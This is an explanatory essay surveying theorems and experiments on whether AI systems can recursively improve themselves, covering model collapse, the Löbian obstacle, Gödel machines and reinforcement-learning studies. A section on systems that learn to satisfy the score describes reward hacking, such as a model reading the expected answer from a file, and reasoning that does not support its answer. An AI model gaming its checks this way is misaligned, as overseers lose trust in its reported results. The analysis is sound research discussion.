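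The engineers did not create the regularities, and a machine can exploit them too. It also gains information about where to look next each time an evaluator scores a candidate. Dembski and Marks count such feedback as active information, so their theorem does not exclude it. An objector can still point out that people chose the evaluator. That is a form of the dependence claim, and a theorem about averages does not show whether people will always have to choose it.

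### Models that train on their own output

Zenil's main result concerns a series of models in which each one trains on text from the one before. Let *P* be the distribution of authentic data, such as everything that people have written, and let Qₜ be the distribution of what the model produces in generation *t*. The training data for the next model are a mixture in which a share αₜ is fresh and authentic:

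αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

If αₜ is zero, each model learns only from a finite sample of its predecessor's output. Zenil argues that when the models can fit their samples closely, their entropy, a measure of variety, falls on average from one generation to the next. This happens because samples miss rare items. An item that makes up one part in *N* of a model's output will be absent from about 37 percent of samples of size *N*. A successor that fits such a sample exactly never produces the missing item, and no later generation can recover it. Researchers have observed the same loss in experiments and call it model collapse. Zenil also argues that random errors accumulate when the share of fresh data shrinks to zero, so the models drift away from the truth.

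The result changes completely if outside data keep arriving. For a constant share α above zero, and models that can represent any distribution exactly, Zenil derives

Qₜ = [1 − (1 − α)^*t*]*P* + (1 − α)^*t* Q₀

The second term is what remains of the first model, including its errors. If a tenth of the data is fresh each time, the second term's weight after 50 generations is 0.9^50, or about half of one percent, and the series converges on *P*. In this idealised case, the series still converges if the share of fresh data shrinks towards zero, provided that the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. With finite samples, convergence also requires the random errors in each generation to shrink fast enough.

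Neither outcome covers a system that becomes better than its data. The best possible result in Zenil's model is a perfect copy of *P*. If *P* is human work, a program that plays chess better than any person differs from *P*, and that difference counts as error.

The model also assumes that each generation trains on an unfiltered sample of the last one's output. If an AI system solves a type of problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and only the correct solutions go into the training data, its successor learns from a collection that the system would almost never have produced unaided. Zenil accepts that a perfect verifier, such as the rules of a game, can drive improvement without new data, as it did with AlphaZero. He therefore limits the impossibility results to domains where no formal, executable environment can determine what is true, which excludes much of mathematics and programming.

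For other domains, Zenil argues that a learned evaluator will degrade in the same way as the model, and that a model will learn to exploit a crude, fixed evaluator. Both are serious problems, but the entropy theorem does not prove that they are unavoidable. Zenil also proposes a route to sustained self-improvement, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods that search for short programs to explain the data.

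Tom Schaul is more optimistic about closed systems. In a position paper that Chen and colleagues summarise, he argues that an agent in such a system can master any capability if its feedback is informative enough and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. The feedback condition fails in Zenil's purely imitative loop because nothing in the loop distinguishes a good output from a bad one.

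### Benthall's argument from prediction

A system that does not train on its own output may still run out of ways to improve. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. Benthall suggests that recalcitrance might rise because a system finds the easy improvements first.

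To estimate recalcitrance, Benthall looks at prediction, an ability that intelligent systems need for almost everything else. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D* is

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*)*P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

Here *P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data are observed. Benthall identifies four ways a system could predict better. It can compute the formula more accurately, until the computation is exact. It can compute it faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, but Benthall holds that it cannot choose one intelligently, because a prior is by definition whatever the system has not learned from data. Finally, it can collect better data, which requires contact with the world. Benthall concludes that a system will not improve very much by rewriting its own algorithms, and that an intelligence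 explosion would depend on new hardware and data, but concedes that the argument is not decisive.

These limits exist, but the argument does not show how far away they are. Computing Bayes's formula perfectly for a rich set of hypotheses is far beyond any computer, which leaves much room for better approximations. Chess programs improved for decades even though perfect play was an absolute limit from the start. The steady growth in Benthall's slower case has no ceiling, so the formula counts against an explosion but not against continued self-improvement. AI companies also buy hardware and acquire data all the time.

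### Machines that stay in their class

Theorems about computability establish which questions a machine could answer with unlimited time and memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this in every case. Mathematicians can still define an imaginary "hypercomputer" that does, and they use such definitions to sort machines into higher and lower classes.

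Selmer Bringsjord, who helped devise the Lovelace Test, used these classes in 2012 to argue against expecting an intelligence explosion. He argued that a machine in one class cannot create a machine in a higher one. If an ordinary computer produced the complete program of a machine that solved the halting problem, the computer could run that program and solve the problem itself, which Turing showed to be impossible. If much greater intelligence belongs to a higher class, a series of ordinary computers can never reach it.

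Lu proves a general version of the theorem for systems that modify themselves. The system can have access to any fixed source of answers, which Lu calls *A*, and it can rewrite its memory, its training procedure, its evaluator and the part that proposes improvements. As long as a computer with access to *A* could carry out each rewrite, the whole process can reliably decide only questions that such a computer could already decide, because one such computer can simulate the entire process, including the rewrites. Adding a new source of answers can enlarge the set of questions the system can decide, but adding a fixed, finite file cannot, because the original program could have included that file.

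Chen and colleagues interpret an earlier version of Lu's paper as showing that internal revision cannot produce the jump in capability that many accounts of recursive self-improvement assume. In the current version, Lu states that the theorem puts no upper bound on practical improvement. The class is based on what a system could do with unlimited time, so it does not distinguish a weak program from a strong one. For example, Samuel's checkers program and the AI systems that settled open mathematical problems in 2026 both run on ordinary computers.

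A machine would have to leave this class to surpass people only if people were outside it. Bringsjord has long argued that they are, but nobody has shown that a person can solve the halting problem in general. Unless people are outside the class, the theorem doesn't rule out an ordinary computer becoming better than people at every task they perform.

Lu also considers whether self-improvement must always depend on people, and says the halting problem does not imply this. An example about information comes closer to supporting the claim. Suppose a person privately picks 0 or 1 as a goal, and nothing else in the world reveals the choice. No system can guarantee the right answer without hearing from that person, but one message is enough for a system to act on the choice forever. The example supports the claim that systems depend on people for goals that exist only in someone's head, but it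 does not show that people must stay involved.

### Yampolskiy's other limits

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that deliberate recursive self-improvement is impossible. The proof starts with a program defined as unable to solve some problem. If the program modifies itself and then solves the problem, it could already solve the problem, because the modification was part of its method. That contradicts the definition, so no modification the program makes to itself can enable it to solve the problem.

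The proof uses "able" in two senses. If it means "able now, in the time available", a program can improve itself without contradiction, just as a child who cannot read can learn to. If it means "able eventually, counting everything the program might turn itself into", the conclusion is true but does not rule out self-improvement, because a program that was going to make itself superhuman would count as superhuman from the start.

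Yampolskiy suggests that an AI system may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, and adds that a system would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left for the results. But a program can obtain its own complete code without containing an endless series of copies of itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program that simulates its own source code. They see no evidence that present language models have such complete access to themselves. A designer can still make progress without full understanding, since engineers already train networks that they cannot explain.

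In the 1940s, John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines and reached a related conclusion. Zhang and colleagues quote his view that machines below a critical size can only build simpler ones, while machines above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so. By complexity he meant roughly "the potentiality to do things", which he never defined precisely. His view was therefore a conjecture about capability, and the bound on algorithmic complexity does not contradict it.

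Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property that depends on what it computes, such as playing chess perfectly. A system therefore has no infallible general method of recognising better successors. Human programmers have no such method either, but they still improve software because they work with particular programs and can test them. Yampolskiy grants that the theorem need not apply to programs designed for a purpose.

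Some of Yampolskiy's limits are real. The speed of light and quantum noise restrict all computing, and nobody can improve on perfect play in checkers, which researchers have solved. But these limits come from physics or the task, so they are the same whoever designed the system. Other limits assume that certain problems are hard. Yampolskiy writes that if P and NP are different, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, however intelligent the solver. That assumption is unproved, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 is a reason not to base a limit on this kind of conjecture.

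### Approving a successor by proof

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change was worth making. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its software and what is known of its environment, along with a utility function that defines success. The proof searcher works through proofs until it finds one showing that switching to a particular new program would bring more utility than continuing to search. The machine then switches, which can replace any part of it, including the proof searcher.

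*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) states the main result, the Global Optimality Theorem. The machine might find a better rewrite if it kept searching, so a proof that it should switch now also proves that waiting is not worthwhile. In this sense, no rewrite can leave the machine stuck with a merely local improvement. The guarantee is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and it fails if the axioms misdescribe the world.

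The Gödel machine shows that logic does not prevent a program from improving every part of itself, but not that such a machine would make much progress. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine may have to ignore a useful change because it cannot prove that the change is useful. Proofs about how a large neural network will behave in the world are also extremely hard to find, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The 2007 paper says that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either, but this is true only of rewrites that come with a proof, and people often discover useful changes by trying them.

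A more specific difficulty arises when the successor must also act on proofs. LessWrong's *tiling agents* uses the word "tiling" for an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. It arises as follows:

1. An agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action serves its goal.
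2. It is about to build a successor that will follow the same rule, with the same axioms, in situations that the first agent cannot foresee.
3. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove from *T* that whatever the successor proves will be true. For every statement *S*, it needs "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*".
4. Löb's theorem says that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" only when *T* already proves *S* itself.
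5. *T* can therefore prove the general principle only if it proves every statement, including the false ones.

An agent with consistent axioms can't approve its successor in this way. It can approve one that reasons from weaker axioms, if *T* proves those axioms sound, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed partial solutions. A human engineer who reasoned only from *T* and demanded the same general proof would face the same obstacle.

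### Approving a successor by testing

A system can avoid the obstacle by testing its successors instead of proving that their reasoning is sound. It gives each candidate a set of tasks and keeps the candidate if it performs well enough. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) treats this as one of two basic approaches to the problem, along with searching for provable improvements. Zhang and colleagues find that current self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

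Passing tests does not by itself guarantee that a candidate follows the intended rule. In Lu's example, one rule gives "yes" when exactly one of a number's last two binary digits is 1, and another gives "yes" when the third digit from the end is 1. The rules agree on 3, 5 and 6 but disagree on 1, so someone who tests a candidate only on the first three numbers can't tell which rule it follows. Testing 1, 2 and 4 instead is enough to determine the rule's answer for every number, provided the tester already knows that the rule belongs to a certain simple family. Tests can therefore give certainty when combined with a proof about the family, but Lu shows that no general procedure can supply such proofs for arbitrary programs.

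Even when tests can't identify a rule with certainty, they can show that errors are uncommon. Lu ran 600 trials with rules of this type in which some of the informative inputs rarely came up. Random inputs identified the rule with certainty in only 5 percent of the trials. But a statistical test that aimed for an error rate of at most 2 percent approved the learner in 91 percent of the trials, and the approved learners had an average error rate of about a third of one percent.

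In a long series of successors, small risks add up. If each approval has a 1 percent chance of letting through a worse system, the chance that 100 approvals in a row are all correct is about 37 percent. A developer can limit the damage by keeping old versions and going back to one if later tests detect the fault.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's score on programming benchmarks and its potential for further self-improvement. Choosing the highest scorer each time may therefore discard an agent whose descendants would have been better. A Gödel machine would avoid this problem in theory, because its proofs cover all later consequences.

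### What each result excludes

| Result | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on algorithmic complexity | A closed program learning facts that its starting state leaves open | Large gains in speed and skill; anything learned from outside |
| Data processing inequality | More information about a source from reworking the same data | Better use of the information in the data; new measurements |
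| No free lunch and conservation of information | A search method that beats blind search on average over all possible problems | Better search on problems that have regularities |
| Zenil on self-training | Keeping rare knowledge by imitating finite samples of one's own output | Training with fresh data or with a formal verifier |
| Benthall on prediction | Endless gains in prediction from better algorithms alone | How large the gains are before the limit; new hardware and data |
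| Bringsjord's argument and Lu's theorem | An ordinary computer rewriting itself into one that solves the halting problem | Performance far above human level on tasks that computers can do |
| Rice's theorem | An infallible method of recognising improvement in every possible program | Recognising it in particular programs |
| Global Optimality Theorem | A Gödel machine making a rewrite that is worse by its own axioms and goal | Whether it ever finds a rewrite; useful changes that have no proof |
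| Löb's theorem | A consistent system proving in general that a successor with the same axioms reasons soundly | Successors with weaker axioms; testing, without a guarantee |

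## How search and checking produce new abilities

None of these theorems rules out a process that tries many candidates and keeps the good ones. Reinforcement learning works this way. The system makes attempts, an evaluator scores them, and training adjusts the system based on the scores. After each round, the adjusted system proposes new candidates, including some that the earlier system would almost never have produced. Nobody needs to know a good candidate beforehand, as long as the evaluator can recognise one.

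### The gap between generating and checking

A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Many tasks in mathematics and programming are also easier to check than to solve, and the loop depends on this difference.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and an evaluator accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the evaluator accepts 180 of the 200 correct solutions and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69 percent of the accepted solutions are correct. A successor that learned to imitate the accepted solutions exactly would be right 69 percent of the time. A second round would raise this to 95 percent, and a third to more than 99 percent.

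In general, if the evaluator accepts a share *a* of correct solutions and a share *b* of wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a correct attempt:

new odds = (*a*/*b*) × old odds

In the example *a*/*b* is 9, so the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4 and then to 81:4. An evaluator that accepts right and wrong solutions equally often leaves the odds unchanged, and one that accepts wrong solutions more often makes the model worse. If a model never produces a correct solution, its odds stay at zero, however good the evaluator is. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a model copies accepted solutions imperfectly and may not apply what it learns to other problems.

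*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the gain in expected quality from using a verifier's scores to weight a generator's outputs. In the example, the gap is 49 percentage points in the first round. The outputs must also vary, because weighting identical answers differently can't improve their expected quality.

A model can even be its own verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures the gap by comparing the accuracy of a single attempt with that of an answer selected from several, for example by majority vote. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, a vote among many attempts will almost always pick the right one. The model can then train on the winning answers without being told which are correct. But if its most common answer is wrong, the vote picks that answer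 and training reinforces the mistake.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, shows how much the loop can achieve. Its engineers supplied the rules of Go, the board representation, the neural network's architecture and the search method. They gave it no human games, and the network's weights started out random.

The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 possible continuations, concentrating on moves to which the network gives a high probability or that have led to good positions so far. This search usually finds a better move than the network's most probable one, because it takes account of what could happen next. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then brings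 the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network something better to learn from. Search still added a great deal at the end of training. DeepMind rated the finished program at nearly 5,200 on the Elo scale, but the same network without search at only about 3,050. A lead of 400 points on this scale means that a player should score about ten times as much as the opponent.

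After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person would have needed a lifetime to improve as much, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, with a new network for each game. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

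The evaluator in this loop was the rule for deciding who has won, which a beginner can apply. It contained no advice about good play, yet it was enough to train a program that no person could beat. An evaluator can therefore be less skilled than the system that learns from it.

Go suits the method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly with almost no computation, a program can't trick the scoring into counting a loss as a win, and an opponent of exactly the right strength is always available. Few tasks outside board games have all these advantages.

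### Models that set their own problems

A language model usually practises on problems that people wrote, and these may run out or be too easy or too hard to teach it anything. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, one model both writes the problems and solves them. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a code interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it has to work out a missing part, such as the output from the program and the input, or a program that fits several inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks the answer. The proposer earns no reward for a problem that the solver always solves or never solves, so it learns to set problems near the limit of the solver's ability.

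R-Zero uses a Challenger and a Solver that start from the same base model. It has no interpreter to check answers and treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, so it depends on the majority being right. Agent0 extends the idea to agents, with one model setting tasks for another that can use tools. Chen and colleagues note that none of these methods uses tasks written by people. But people wrote the text that the base model learned from and chose the rule for rewarding the model that sets the tasks.

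These systems often become unstable. According to Chen and colleagues, proposers tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn the reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. They cite a study that found collapse is the default when the problems entering the training data aren't filtered or the reward isn't anchored to something outside the loop. Problem writing therefore has its own evaluator, and a weak rule for what counts as a good problem can stall the solver even if every answer is checked perfectly.

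### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Language models also differ from AlphaGo Zero because they start reinforcement learning with what they learned in pretraining, not with random numbers. A model that solves a problem after reinforcement learning might therefore have been able to solve it before, only rarely. This matters for the ceiling claim because a loop that only makes existing solutions more frequent will stop improving the model once they are all frequent.

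Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*. They let a model try each problem *k* times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can reach at all. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of solving the problem within *k* attempts is

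1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Its average pass@1 is 26 percent, but its pass@256 is almost 100 percent, because it will nearly always solve B at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises A to 95 percent and reduces B to zero, pass@1 rises to about 48 percent while pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

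Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The results, as percentages of problems solved, were:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
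|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of them among the 23. To check whether the base model had just guessed the answers, the researchers read its solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning.

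Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning leaves a model limited to what its base model can already do, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can take it further. They did not think this limit applied to all reinforcement learning, since AlphaGo Zero had improved without it. Their explanation is that a language model can produce so many different texts that it needs pretraining to find any correct ones, but pretraining also keeps it close to the kinds of solution it has already learned. Samples that differ from these are mostly nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes them less likely.

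Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion with ProRL, also in 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and reported that it solved problems the base model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. They argued that earlier studies had concentrated on fields such as mathematics, where the base models were already well trained.

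Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of the ProRL researchers, then tested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*. They compared each model with its base on 3,404 questions, allowing about 1,000 to 16,000 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

The same study shows why single examples can mislead. On a hard puzzle about colouring graphs, the first ProRL model answered 96 percent of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 percent at the first attempt and the base model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 percent and the base model 40 percent. On three other kinds of puzzle,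 ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Early training favors solutions that already work, which can narrow the range of solutions a model finds, but much longer training gives rare solutions time to become common.

### The experiments of 2026

Several experiments from 2026 support the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 of Qwen3-14B rose by 2.1 percentage points after training while pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But another 2,000 training steps produced what the paper calls a modest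 genuine gain in reasoning.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) located where in a model's text the improvement from reinforcement learning occurs. Training had raised a small model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10 to 19 percent. The researchers let the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's next token only where the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Starting the base model's solutions with the word "Alright" was enough to recover 35 percent. Much of the gain came from a few decisions about how to start and when to change course.

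However, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggested, although the mixture's lead over the base model was small enough to be chance.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) has the best evidence on the other side, because the researchers controlled everything their model had seen. They trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language in which rules replace one string of symbols with another. They pretrained it only on single steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded that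 limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved such problems within 16. Because the researchers could check every step against the known rules, they saw how this happened. The model first became better at single steps, then began to combine several into one valid step, and finally reused these combinations on new problems. For example, given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a".

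This also happened in a language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. On circuits too long to simplify gate by gate, the model learned valid shortcuts that its earlier version rarely found in 1,024 attempts. It also applied one kind of shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits, although nothing in its training had demonstrated or required it.

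*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model more reliable at subtasks it can already solve. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each right half of the time, it will complete all ten in about one attempt out of a thousand. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it will complete the whole solution in about 60 percent of attempts.

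The earlier training still matters. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, the shortcuts did not reliably appear unless pretraining had included chains of reductions. Seeing the same number of isolated reductions was not enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned to reason forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or both. Reinforcement learning improved the models with one method only on the type of problem that suited it. The model with both learned when to use each of the methods it already had.

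A loop also gains nothing from problems it never solves. In the most common training method, the program compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability in each of three rounds. With this small amount of help from outside the loop, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

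These results support the claim that short reinforcement learning runs on familiar kinds of problem mostly make existing solutions more reliable, but not the stronger claim that reinforcement learning never adds ability. Nearly all the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the longest runs on the largest models.

Even the weaker claim is about what a model can do at least once in hundreds of attempts, whereas a capability is something a system can do reliably. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt succeeded. Training builds some of the evaluator's judgement into the model, so it succeeds without needing the evaluator each time.

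The phrase "already in the base model" also needs a stated limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could produce any proof if it ran for long enough. Yue and colleagues point out that random typing could too. Using the phrase without a limit repeats the mistake of the origination claim, which treats every consequence of the builders' choices as something they already had.

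For repeated self-improvement, the fall in pass@256 may matter more than where each solution came from, because the next round can only reward solutions the model still produces. If each round makes the attempts more alike, later rounds produce fewer unusual solutions to reward, and improvement slows even though scores have been rising.

### Training on a model's own text

The loop can also run without the checking step, with each model learning from whatever the previous one wrote. Zenil's theorem covers this case, and Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported the resulting model collapse in *Nature*. Fresh data can prevent this collapse, and so can a sound evaluator if the selected outputs stay varied. Practical systems therefore don't have to run a purely closed loop, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but nobody has established how little outside data is enough.

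Text that a model writes can be good training material. The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* describes attempts to loosen each of the three limits that it says human creators place on current models. One method helps a model learn from a small, specialised collection of documents by expanding it into many varied texts about the same material. Another has a model produce extra pretraining text from a fixed amount of human writing, without help from a more fully trained model. These methods cannot add facts about the world that their sources lack. Like the chess endgame tables, they put existing information into a form that a system can use more easily.

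The thesis treats the third limit, reliance on training algorithms that people discover, as a search problem. An AI system proposes changes to learning algorithms, and a program runs them and measures the results. The system can therefore explore more configurations than researchers could try by hand. Unlike the first two methods, this search adds information from outside the model, because each experiment tests how well an algorithm works.

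### Failed self-correction

When a model makes a mistake because of a false belief, it will often rely on the same belief to check its answer. Chen and colleagues report an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. In a later experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent, and the models mostly reworded their earlier work. They started making progress again after a single step of outside verification in the third round.

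Reinforcement learning has since made models better at catching their own errors, which depends on knowing when to check. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiments, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with about 0.3 times for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell from 10 percent to 4.5 percent.

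### Systems that learn to satisfy the score

An evaluator that is right most of the time can still steer a loop toward wrong answers, because the loop searches for whatever scores well. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 attempts were correct. Suppose that 10 of the 800 wrong attempts use a trick that the evaluator always accepts, such as reading the expected answer from a file. Correct solutions pass only 90 percent of the time, so each round makes the trick about 11 percent more common relative to them. The model's true accuracy rises to 93 percent in the third round and then starts to fall, even though the evaluator's scores keep rising. By the twenty-ninth round, the trick is more common than correct solutions.

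Chen and colleagues recount that Leo Gao and colleagues found a similar curve in experiments with learned evaluators. As a model optimised harder against the evaluator's score, the true quality of its output first rose and then fell. When a model's reward depends on its own confidence, training reinforces its most confident errors the most.

Even a correct test may cover only part of what people want. The final answer to a math problem is easy to check, but a model can reach it by unsound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the answer does not ensure that the written reasoning supports or influences that answer.

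A system can sometimes detect that its internal score has stopped tracking real improvement. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which improved a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. Its internal score kept reaching new highs while results on an external test stayed flat. Because the system had both measurements to compare, it detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate.

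### When improvement can continue

Schaul's three conditions for mastering a capability in a closed system help sort these failures. Gaming and failed self-correction violate the first condition, that feedback must be informative and match the goal. A proposer that keeps setting the same kind of problem violates the second, that experience must be broad enough. The third is that the system must have enough capacity. A small network may fail to store a skill even if its training is ideal.

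AlphaGo Zero did well on all three, but playing millions of games did not guarantee broad experience. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way and plays better than any person. Their program won nearly every game by steering KataGo into positions that self-play had rarely produced, and amateurs could copy the method.

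Of the three conditions, the quality of feedback seems to explain most of the difference between successful and unsuccessful systems. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Running a program on tests comes next, since a faulty program may pass. Learned judges rank lower, and a model's confidence in its own answer ranks last. In the papers they surveyed, systems with more reliable evaluators showed stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

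Part of the pattern may reflect what researchers can demonstrate, since a system without a good evaluator might improve without anyone being able to prove it. But in the experiments, adding a single outside check restarted a stalled loop, which suggests that the evaluator itself makes much of the difference.

### The ceiling when people write the evaluator

Defenders of the ceiling claim can point out that people wrote the rules of Go, the proof checker and the tests. How much these evaluators limit the systems that learn from them depends on what they measure. SPIN, a method in which a model trains against its own previous version, rewards answers that resemble those in a fixed set of data. It provably converges on that data, so if people wrote the answers, the model can at best match them. AlphaZero also trains against itself with an evaluator that people wrote, but that evaluator rewards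 winning, so it does not hold the system to a human level.

A proof checker is more like the rules of Go. It accepts any correct proof in its formal language, including proofs that no person could find, and its programmers did not need to know any of them. It is limited only by what that language can express and prove, which goes far beyond present mathematics. A learned judge that copies human ratings sets a much lower limit. It may correctly score work that is somewhat better than the raters could produce, but beyond some point a system trained against it will learn more about the judge's mistakes than about quality.

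The search can also fail to find solutions that the evaluator would accept. A proof checker would accept a proof of any provable conjecture, but it gives a model no guidance if every attempt fails. Solving easier problems first can give the model the parts it needs, as in the experiments with shortcuts, and a teacher can supply a first example. Whether either is enough depends on the problem, and the system's original design does not determine the answer.

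Anyone defending a ceiling claim must therefore name the evaluator and the search, and say which results the two cannot reach together. Pointing out that people wrote the test is not enough, because even a one-page test can reward skills that its writers lack. Human authorship of the test does support a version of the dependence claim, because once a system passes every test it has, someone or something must write a harder one. For work that requires research taste, such as choosing a research problem, nobody has yet written a reliable test.

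## Programs that rewrite themselves and why many stall

Reinforcement learning changes a network's numbers but not the training program that makes the changes. That isn't enough for Good's argument, in which each machine has to be better than the last at designing machines. The experiments closest to what Good described use programs that edit their own code, sometimes including the code that proposes the edits. Many of these programs improved for a while and then stalled, as the ceiling claim predicts.

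### A compiler that compiles itself

In his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against an intelligence explosion. A compiler translates source code, which people write, into instructions that a processor can run. A good compiler also arranges the instructions to run quickly. A compiler has source code of its own, so it can compile itself.

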